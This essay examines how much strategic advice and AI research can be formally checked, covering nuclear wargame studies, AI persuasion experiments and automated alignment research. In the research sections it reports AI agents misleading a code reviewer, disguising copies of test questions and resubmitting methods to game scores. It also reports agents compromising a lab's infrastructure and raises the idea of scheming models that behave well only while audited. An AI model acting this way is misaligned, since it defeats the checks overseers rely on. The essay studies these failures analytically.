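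Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out what the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio hopes to achieve by 2030. They want more than 80% of companies that supply DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened, and 90% of those would catch a particular dangerous order, a customer who placed it with a randomly chosen company would have a 72% chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9). The chance would be much lower for a customer who knew which companies to avoid, so Monrad and colleagues also want suppliers and governments to limit what they disclose so that no one can work out which companies those are.

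## Advice to governments, armed forces and companies

The sanctions memo has so far stood for work that no machine can check. The full argument for this has four premises:

- People disagree about the goals of strategic advice, so they can't agree on a specification.
- Its consequences depend on how other people respond, so any true world model is too loose to prove much.
- Nobody sees what would have happened under different advice, so even the outcome doesn't show whether the advice was good.
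- Advice works by changing the reader's mind, and the reader is usually the person who is supposed to check it.

Disputed goals and unpredictable responses prevent a formal proof. The other two premises weaken track records and human review, which people might use in place of a proof.

### Four kinds of advice

The premises fit some advice much better than others. Suppose an army has to move 600 tonnes of supplies to a base by Friday, and each of three roads can carry 300 tonnes in that time. The officers agree on the goal. The enemy can respond by closing a road, but checking that a plan survives the loss of any one road involves only three cases, and in each the other two roads can carry 2 × 300 = 600 tonnes. If the enemy can close two roads, no plan can deliver all the supplies on time. The army moves supplies every week, so it can also compare planning methods over time. How well the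 AI writes does not affect how much the roads can carry. A machine can therefore check most of this schedule, but it cannot check whether the base is worth holding.

A recommendation to buy a competitor for £500m is harder to check. Company directors have a clearer goal than ministers, because the law in many countries requires them to act in the company's interests, but they may disagree about how to weigh next year's profit against the next decade's. The result also depends on whether regulators object, a rival bids or the best engineers leave. If the merger goes ahead, the company will never learn how it would have done without it. Economists can compare many firms that merged with similar firms that didn't, but this gives an average effect, not the effect of this merger. The recommendation may also affect the result, since a board that finds it convincing may spend more on making the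 merger work.

The main difficulty in checking a target assessment, such as a claim that a certain building is an ammunition store, is that nobody can specify what an ammunition store looks like, just as nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like. The premises leave this difficulty out. The claim is either true or false, whatever anyone's goals are, but a strike may destroy the evidence of what was inside. The decision to attack does involve a disputed judgment, because the law of armed conflict forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A machine can check that the building isn't on a list of hospitals, but it can't determine what counts as excessive.

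All four premises apply fully to advice during a nuclear crisis. A president has to weigh the country's survival, its promises to allies and the lives of foreign civilians, and the best move depends on what one opponent believes. History doesn't help much. Payne (2026) points out in *AI Arms and Influence* that no great-power crisis in 80 years has led to the use of nuclear weapons, so we can't tell whether leaders handled those crises well or were lucky.

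### Who uses AI for advice

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that AI software had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that people checked its suggestions. She said Central Command had also tried a system that recommended weapons and plans of attack, but it frequently did worse than people. This trial predated the current generation of models.

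The Pentagon has since made AI much more widely available. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and in December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial language models. These announcements don't show which decisions staff use AI for.

Accounts of AI use in particular military operations rely mostly on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Claude's role was unclear. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists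 and described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). An AI could still write the assessments and the list of options that the humans choose from.

Some politicians have said they ask chatbots for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. Records that New Scientist obtained the same year show that Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. Officials also use AI for more routine work. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot for tasks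 like drafting and summarising, and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day.

The evidence on company boards is weaker. International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, announced in 2024 that an AI would attend its board meetings as a non-voting observer. SAP, which sells business software with AI features, reported in 2025 that 44% of the American executives it surveyed would overrule a decision they had already planned if AI advised them to. Executives may not act as they say they would in a survey, and SAP benefits from the result.

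Neither this evidence nor the usage logs show how often people have followed an AI's recommendation on a decision of national importance, or what would have happened if they hadn't.

### Simulated crises

Researchers can observe how models behave in invented crises. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run imaginary countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

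Payne tested newer models in longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once, choosing from about 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the software imitated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more severe one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told.

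At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated slightly less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. Threats rarely worked, as opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

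The lack of concessions may reflect the rules as much as the models. Each turn, the side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that conceded would therefore usually lose territory, and a big enough loss ended the game. Real leaders sometimes gain by conceding. In 1962 the United States secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey, which helped end the Cuban missile crisis.

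Of the three models, GPT-5.2 changed most between games. It lost all four of its games without a deadline against the other two and won six of its eight games with one. If deadlines made no difference, its six defeats would include all four games without a deadline only about 3% of the time. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have caused the change. Whatever the cause, someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have thought it far more restrained than it was in crises with one.

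Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models single questions instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the options were to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

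Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its escalation answers. This looks like the opposite of Payne's result, but part of the difference is arithmetic. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained about 31 choices. If every choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

The rest of the gap up to 95% must have another explanation. The models and scenarios were different, and the opponents in Payne's game could provoke each other over many turns, with escalation rewarded.

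The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues changed only the language of the question they gave to nine models. They report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to say whether to launch when asked directly, but all nine answered when the question was presented as a move in an academic game.

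A machine could test whether an AI adviser's advice is stable by asking the same question many times and rejecting answers that vary. But consistent advice can still be bad. In Jensen and colleagues' study, Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

These experiments can't show which answers were wrong. Jensen and colleagues don't provide correct answers or human answers to compare with the models', partly because experts can disagree starkly. Some differences between countries may be appropriate, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The fixed options also affected the answers. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. The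 simulations also don't show what a leader would do after reading the advice.

### Persuasion and human review

People have to check advice that a machine can't, and an AI that is good at persuasion can make their approval a less reliable sign that the advice is good. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this skill in 18,978 online conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated it again.

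The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then trained with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but the AI still did better.

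In another experiment, the AI competed with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p, making the AI roughly three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p, but the AI's lead of about 15p is better established. The canvassers had to type, however, and might do better face to face.

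The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. How much people felt their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is perfect).

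A persuasive AI can weaken human review, which is useful only if the reviewer is more likely to approve good advice than bad. Suppose 20% of an AI's memos give bad advice, and a reviewer approves 90% of the good memos and 30% of the bad ones. Then 0.06 / (0.72 + 0.06), or about 8%, of the approved memos are bad. If a more persuasive AI raises the approval rates to 97% and 70%, the figure rises to 0.14 / (0.776 + 0.14), or about 15%. If the reviewer approves everything, it is 20%, the same as with no review. An AI's persuasiveness doesn't affect whether a proof checker accepts its proof.

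The experiments don't show that the effect on real reviewers would be this large. The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy with a stranger, while an official reviewing a memo may know the subject, take days over it and consult colleagues. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The AI also had instructions to persuade, which an adviser normally wouldn't have.

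When participants in the opinion experiments answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. These results are reassuring about elections that are months away, but less so about an order that a minister may sign the same afternoon they talk to the AI.

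Limiting the length of an AI's memos and the number of claims in them would probably help, and would give reviewers time to check each claim. These limits wouldn't remove the problem, since the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater.

### Splitting a recommendation into parts

The best reply to the four premises is that advice can be checked in parts. A recommendation contains sums, citations, legal claims and calculations within a model, and a machine can check many of these even if it can't check the conclusion.

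Suppose a coastguard wants 12 rescue helicopters and an AI recommends supplier A over supplier B. A charges £38m for each helicopter and £1.5m a year to maintain it. B charges £30m and £2.2m. The recommendation splits roughly like this:

| Part | What a machine can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The totals follow from the prices in the bids | Whether the supplier will keep to its prices |
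| Citations | The quoted test report exists and contains the quoted range | Whether the test resembled a real rescue |
| Law | Both bids arrived on time and include the required documents | Whether a past scandal makes a supplier unfit |
| Coverage | From the chosen bases, the fleet reaches every point in the rescue zone within an hour, given the modelled speeds and weather | Whether an hour is soon enough and the weather model is right |
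| Choice | A is cheaper over a stated lifetime | How long the fleet will fly, and whether to buy helicopters at all |

The recommendation depends on the lifetime. Ignoring interest and inflation, the costs in millions of pounds over T years are

A: 12 × (38 + 1.5T)

B: 12 × (30 + 2.2T)

A is cheaper over 20 years, at £816m against £888m for B, but B is cheaper over 10 years, at £624m against £636m for A. An AI that favoured A could base its memo on the 20-year period, and every sum in the memo would pass the check.

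To prevent this, the coastguard could ask the AI for a conditional statement instead of a recommendation. The statement would be that A is cheaper if 0.7T is more than 8, or if the fleet flies for more than about 11.4 years. A machine can prove this for every value of T, so people only have to judge how long the helicopters will last. The statement is also harder to use for persuasion, because it shows the assumption that the answer depends on.

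However, an AI can mislead by choosing which conditional statements to report. It might vary the lifetime but not the price of fuel, if fuel makes A look bad. People can limit this by deciding in advance which assumptions the AI must vary and over what range, but only if they know which assumptions matter. Officials have bought things like the helicopters before and could write a reasonable list, but the important assumption about the sanctions might be one nobody in the ministry has thought of.

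How much harm these partial checks would prevent depends on where decisions go wrong. In 2012, Britain's Department for Transport cancelled the award of a major rail franchise after finding mistakes in how officials had calculated the financial guarantees required from bidders. The affair cost taxpayers about £50 million, and checks on the calculations might well have prevented it. Noise and vibration in the British army's Ajax armoured vehicles injured soldiers during trials, which delayed the £5.5 billion programme by years. Checking the sums in the original recommendation wouldn't have revealed the problem.

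If each part of a piece of advice is weighted by the expected harm from errors in it, a machine could perhaps check half or more of a peacetime logistics schedule and between a tenth and a third of a routine procurement recommendation. The fraction would be smaller for a merger or a target assessment, and close to zero for advice in a nuclear crisis. These are guesses, because nobody has sorted past failures of advice by which part was wrong. They also assume that people use the checks as intended. A reader who sees that a machine has verified 90% of the statements in a memo may trust the other 10% more than they should, even if the whole decision depends on those statements.

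### ARIA's certified decision support

In the 2026 plan for the ARIA programme, Ammann describes a version of this idea, in which planning tools make recommendations with "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model". The possible uses she lists include running energy systems, routing transport, managing vaccine supplies and scheduling construction projects. Nearly all resemble the logistics schedule much more than the sanctions memo. The list doesn't include diplomacy, mergers or military targets.

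Her plan partly deals with the missing comparison. One kind of specification would limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For example, a plan for distributing vaccines might have to satisfy

P(a clinic runs out | plan) ≤ P(a clinic runs out | no change) − 0.03

If the model puts the chance of a shortage at 5% without the plan and 2% with it, the plan just passes. A machine can check this calculation, and people judging advice usually don't have such a check. But the 5% comes from the model, since nobody will observe the clinics without the plan if the government adopts it. If the model leaves out that clinics borrow doses from each other, the true chance without the plan may be 1%, and the plan would have made shortages more likely.

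Ammann also recognises that goals can be disputed. She wants affected groups to discuss which risks are acceptable, and wants researchers to develop mathematical methods for combining their preferences. The best-known method of this kind, from the mathematician John Nash, chooses the option with the largest product of everyone's gains over having no agreement. Suppose two groups rate three plans like this:

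| Plan | Gain for patients | Gain for taxpayers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Z | 2 | 7 | 14 |

The rule chooses Y. A machine can prove that this follows from the ratings, but not that the ratings are honest, that the right groups took part, or that the product is the right thing to maximise. If the aim were the largest total gain, all three plans would tie at 9. Choosing the rule is therefore a political decision, although it only has to be made once and people can debate it openly. This approach may be good enough for vaccine deliveries, where the groups want similar things. It is much less promising for sanctions, where one of the most affected parties is the government that the sanctions are meant to hurt.

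In her plan, Ammann accepts a weaker kind of check for scientific and economic models. In fields like epidemiology and macroeconomics, where people are unsure what causes what, she suggests that the goal may have to be consistency rather than correctness. A machine could then show that a forecast of unemployment doesn't contradict the assumptions about wages elsewhere in the same report. A finance minister would find that useful, but two internally consistent reports could still recommend opposite budgets.

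Certified decision support therefore seems realistic for repeated operational decisions with agreed goals, where people can also compare the model with what happens each week. Its value will depend partly on what the tools display. For the helicopters, a green tick next to "Buy from A" would suggest that a machine had checked the decision. If the tool instead displayed "A is cheaper if the fleet flies for more than 11.4 years", the coastguard could see what the machine had proved and would know that it still had to judge whether the fleet would fly that long.

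## Research judgment and AI development

An AI laboratory's work should be easier to check than a minister's, because most of it produces code and measurements. But researchers also have to decide what to study, which experiment would answer the question, and what the results mean. If they decide badly, they can spend months writing correct code without learning anything.

### From idea to paper

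A hospital might use an AI model to predict from its records which patients will need to come back. If the hospital starts admitting much older patients, the predictions could become unreliable without anyone noticing. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and several co-authors studied how to detect such changes in the data, for a type of model that makes predictions from tables. Before that paper was public, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and asked Nguyen to grade the paper the agent wrote.

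Each stage of a project like this contains a different mix of work:

| Stage | A machine can prove | Only tests can show | People have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Whether a detector is worth having |
| Read earlier work | The cited papers exist | Whether their code still gives the published results | Whether an important paper is missing |
| Build a detector | The code computes the stated formula | How often it raises false alarms on given data | Whether the formula is a promising idea |
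| Run experiments | The program stays within its computing budget | Whether the detector notices a given change | Whether the chosen data resemble real changes |
| Draw conclusions | The paper's averages follow from the recorded results | Whether the result repeats on another model | What the result means |
| Write the paper | It has at most nine pages | Whether readers can follow it | Whether it deserves to be published |

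If the paper contained a theorem, a proof checker could settle whether it was true, though not whether it was worth proving.

The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for its own running costs, and rented processors for experiments. It handled the engineering well and worked out why four of the processors kept crashing. But it tried and dropped six approaches in the first 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could exist. Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap" and gave the paper 1 out of 6. A second unpublished paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and its authors gave the agent's version 2 out of 6.

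Formal checks would have caught one fault in each paper, since both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. The more serious complaints were about poorly chosen data and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. A machine could flag that six failures don't logically imply that a seventh attempt will fail, but rejecting every such inference would rule out most of science. Almost every experimental conclusion goes beyond the cases tested, so people have to judge when the evidence is enough.

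AI reviewers found many of the same problems. In fifteen rounds of review, the system's built-in reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one. Human reviewers are also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues report that NeurIPS, the conference both original papers were written for, twice gave the same submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions.

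Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own ideas about how to answer the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated Nguyen's project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same failures, but stronger models have come out since. A better agent might well write a paper that Nguyen would accept, but someone like Nguyen would still have to judge whether it had.

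### AI's share of AI research

AI has improved quickly at research tasks that come with an answer key. One benchmark gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later.

In September 2026 Anthropic also published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says full autonomy would include identifying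 the problem to work on.

Anthropic used Claude to make these ratings. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. If that model rated a tenth of all the work as "led" when Claude had only collaborated on it, the true figure would be 16% rather than 26%. But a constant bias wouldn't easily explain the rise since February, because it would have raised the February figure too. Measures based on staff opinion also have problems. In May, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report.

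The index measures who does the work but not how anyone checks it. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. Raj reports that an automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week for further review, and that about 50 of these reached a person.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

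OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share, although a decision to abandon a line of research takes very few tokens. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main bottleneck. If those tasks are also the hardest to check, formal checks will cover a shrinking share of the work that people still do.

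More code also doesn't mean proportionally more research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, uses this figure to estimate that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can get done, but notes that others at METR disagree.

AI may be getting better at judgment as well. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps that models chose in research sessions with the ones people had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These figures depend on who decides which step was better, and a judge with the same tastes as the model would favour it.

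### Specifying a training program

Much of the code in AI research trains models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to write programs that train small language models to behave better. Each program could train for about 30 minutes on one processor, without data from the tests used to score it or examples written by a more capable model.

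A machine could in principle prove that a program obeys much of this. The specification would list the files the program may open, forbid network connections and limit training steps rather than minutes, because speed depends on the hardware. Chen and colleagues used weaker safeguards. The operating system kept one hidden test out of the agents' reach, and another copy of Claude read each program to look for violations. Some agents tried to mislead this reviewer, which wouldn't work on a proof checker.

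It is well worth proving that limits on access hold. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service that ran its training jobs and restored it with many more restrictions.

The rule about test data is harder to specify completely. A proof can show that a program never opens the test file, but an agent could still add imitations of the test questions to its own training data. Chen and colleagues caught ten attempts to copy a test's format while hiding the resemblance. A machine can reject exact copies, but nobody has a precise definition of "too similar", a problem that DNA screening shares.

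The training itself is simple to specify. A basic method repeatedly adjusts the model's weights w, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by the rule

new w = w − η × g

where g measures how the error on the training examples changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. People can prove that code follows this rule. Such a proof shows that the weights came from a certain procedure and certain data, but it says very little about how the model will behave.

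Suppose the training data contain 1,000 questions in which the user first gives an opinion, and the opinion is always right. A model that tells the truth and a model that always agrees with the user would give the same 1,000 answers, so both would have zero error. A provably correct training program could produce either one.

Adding questions where the user is wrong would distinguish these two models, but people would have to foresee every such confusion. People can also fail to predict the effect of data they have read carefully. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples of insecure code, and some of the models began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

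People could instead try to write a specification for the finished model. Chen and colleagues describe deception as a model "stating something it privately knows to be false when pressured". Nobody has a formula for what a model privately knows, or for whether an arbitrary sentence is true. A test can only approximate this definition, by asking the model the same question with and without pressure.

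A team could probably specify a useful property for most training code, such as limits on data access, but almost nothing about the resulting model's character can currently be formally checked.

### Safety research with a measurable target

Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and saw its score before trying again. It also had to describe each method in a short paper, which the system froze before any results came in. A machine can prove that nobody changed the description afterwards, but not that the method was sensible to try.

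The score for each test was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% has achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the fraction of possible improvement achieved on each of three to five tests. With fractions of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tests, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. This scoring rule made it harder to get a good score by improving only on the easiest test.

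For each of the ten failures, the method that scored best also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on larger models, and mostly held up when an automated auditor questioned the models over several turns. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers had also proposed methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. However, the researchers got up to eight hours and one attempt each, while the agents could learn from their results and submit about 150 methods.

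The number of attempts matters because scores are noisy. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the luckiest would typically score about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, including 26 that agents had resubmitted unchanged to try for a better score. The hidden test gives some protection against this kind of luck.

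In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After training on them, the early version scored 65% in an audit of its alignment (how well it behaves as people intend), compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 60 hours of work, but Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose among its attempts, so the 65% is probably too high.

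Agents can only improve what somebody has thought to measure. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, an audit of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing it. At ten million conversations a day, the model would do it about 100 times daily. Chen and colleagues also point out that some failures may appear only after days of independent work, and that they didn't test whether the improvements survive further training. A more capable model might also recognise the audit and behave well only while it lasts.

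### Research that no measurement settles

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest cases, they check whether a number went up, as Chen and colleagues did. In normal science, they also have to interpret results, but they can run new experiments or check the mathematics. Experiments and formal methods don't help much with what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, and people mostly have to think and argue. He includes some safety research here, such as overall strategies and arguments that a particular system is safe.

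Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part, and wants to use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can reach the same results with the AI's help. If a method of supervising the AI worked in this test, people would have some reason to trust it on questions without a known answer. This evidence would be much weaker if the AI was scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals, because it could cooperate on the test and cheat later.

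In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one commenter objected that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter had found two figures for how long brain cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would confirm both figures. The figures differed because one experiment measured something else, apparently how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between cells. Carlsmith replied that people could test this explanation once someone suggested it, so it wouldn't count as conceptual research in his sense.

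The commenter answered that people can't verify an AI's claim that a paper is missing nothing, just as they can't verify a claim that a program has no security flaws. In Nguyen's project, for example, the agent claimed that no detector could exist, and only someone who thought of a better one could easily have shown that it was wrong. Carlsmith replied that other sciences face the same difficulty, so companies will have strong reasons to solve it. But he accepts that mistakes in safety research can be more serious, because a laboratory can try again after a failed training run but may not get the chance after a dangerous system is wrongly judged safe.

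Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that such a verdict could be wrong even if the AI isn't scheming and every individual study is sound. Suppose a laboratory runs five tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is

0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

If all five tests share one hidden flaw, the chance could be as high as 10%. A machine can check the multiplication, but people have to judge whether the tests are independent. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be harder when AI does the research, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Their example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. If the same agent designed all five tests, it could make that mistake in each. Having different models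 and human teams design the tests would help, although models from different companies learn from much of the same data.

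## An estimate built from its parts

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the coverage share. Expert groups have judged formal verification useful without estimating how much work it could cover. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks it ninth in importance and predicts it will secure "substantial portions of vulnerable components". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says people could use it to prove that AI-written code, the software around AI models and containment measures meet precise specifications. The paper adds that current methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier models behave.

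The closest published number comes from David Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for the ARIA programme Ammann now directs. The thesis describes a hypothetical period in which countries use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The goal is for those systems to earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could. In one chart, the perceived share is 3% now and 6% after a successful programme, when the actual share would be 20% (16.9% in an appendix). These figures are all assumptions in a model of whether rivals would cooperate. They measure profit rather than work, so a small amount of very lucrative verified work could reach the target. Dalrymple has since left the post and turned to a different approach, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*.

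In the LessWrong discussion *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a commenter called the target a "95% safety tax" and doubted that it would tempt anyone without worldwide enforcement. The thesis's own method gives a smaller tax, because the restrictions end. It wants them to last less than 15 years and discounts future income at 5.33% a year. If unconstrained AI earned the same amount every year, the income after year 15 would make up about 46% of the total value today. Earning 5% for 15 years and the full amount afterwards would therefore keep

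0.46 + 0.54 × 0.05 ≈ 49%

That is still a tax of about half.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) offers another rough comparison. It used an AI model to rate 17,951 job tasks from the O*NET database by how easily developers could train AI to do them. The model classified 43.9% of the scored tasks as physical and rated the remaining digital tasks on eight scales. One scale covers how a task's results can be checked, from contested professional judgment (1) to a fully deterministic check by a program (10). The average on that scale was 5.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, about 6% of the digital tasks score 9 or 10.

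Even a rating of 10 may only mean that a program can test the output, and the tasks aren't weighted by stakes, so the ratings are more useful for ranking kinds of work than for estimating how much high-stakes work can be formally checked. Computing jobs scored highest overall, power plant operators and air traffic controllers scored well, and executives scored lowest of any seniority level. Three AI models produced largely similar rankings of occupations, although one gave noticeably higher scores than the other two.

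### One line of the calculation

The estimate multiplies four numbers for each kind of work and adds up the results:

share = Σ (w × s × p × r)

Here w is the weight of that kind of work, s is the part of it that people can specify, p is the part of the specified work that an AI can prove at acceptable cost, and r is the part of the provable work that users would actually send through the check. Suppose code has 50% of the weight, people can specify 40% of it, an AI can prove 50% of that, and users send 50% of the provable part through a checker. Code then contributes

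0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

or 5 percentage points.

The coverage share is the fraction of work that *could* go through a formal check, so calculating it takes only the first three numbers. In this example, code would add 10 percentage points to it. The fourth number shows how much would be checked in practice, which depends on habits, costs and laws as well as technology.

### How much would people send through a check?

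No survey seems to have measured what share of high-stakes software goes through a formal proof. *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* (2024) found that industrial use of TLA+ has surged since 2015, especially among cloud companies. But engineers mainly use it in early design and debugging, and checking a design doesn't guarantee that the finished code follows it, so most of this growth wouldn't count towards r.

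*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) cites surveys in which experts said the obstacles to using formal methods include poor training, academic tools that nobody maintains professionally, a steep learning curve, and a bad fit with how industry designs products. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), based on a survey of practitioners and researchers, also reports missing expertise, awkward tools and slow performance, with obstacles at every stage of development, including maintenance. Maintenance matters because a proof may no longer apply once the program changes. A team that releases a new version every day will probably release without a proof if repairing it takes a week.

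The learning curve may be less of a barrier than experts think. Engineers at Amazon reported in 2015 that colleagues at all levels had learned TLA+ from scratch and gotten useful results within two to three weeks.

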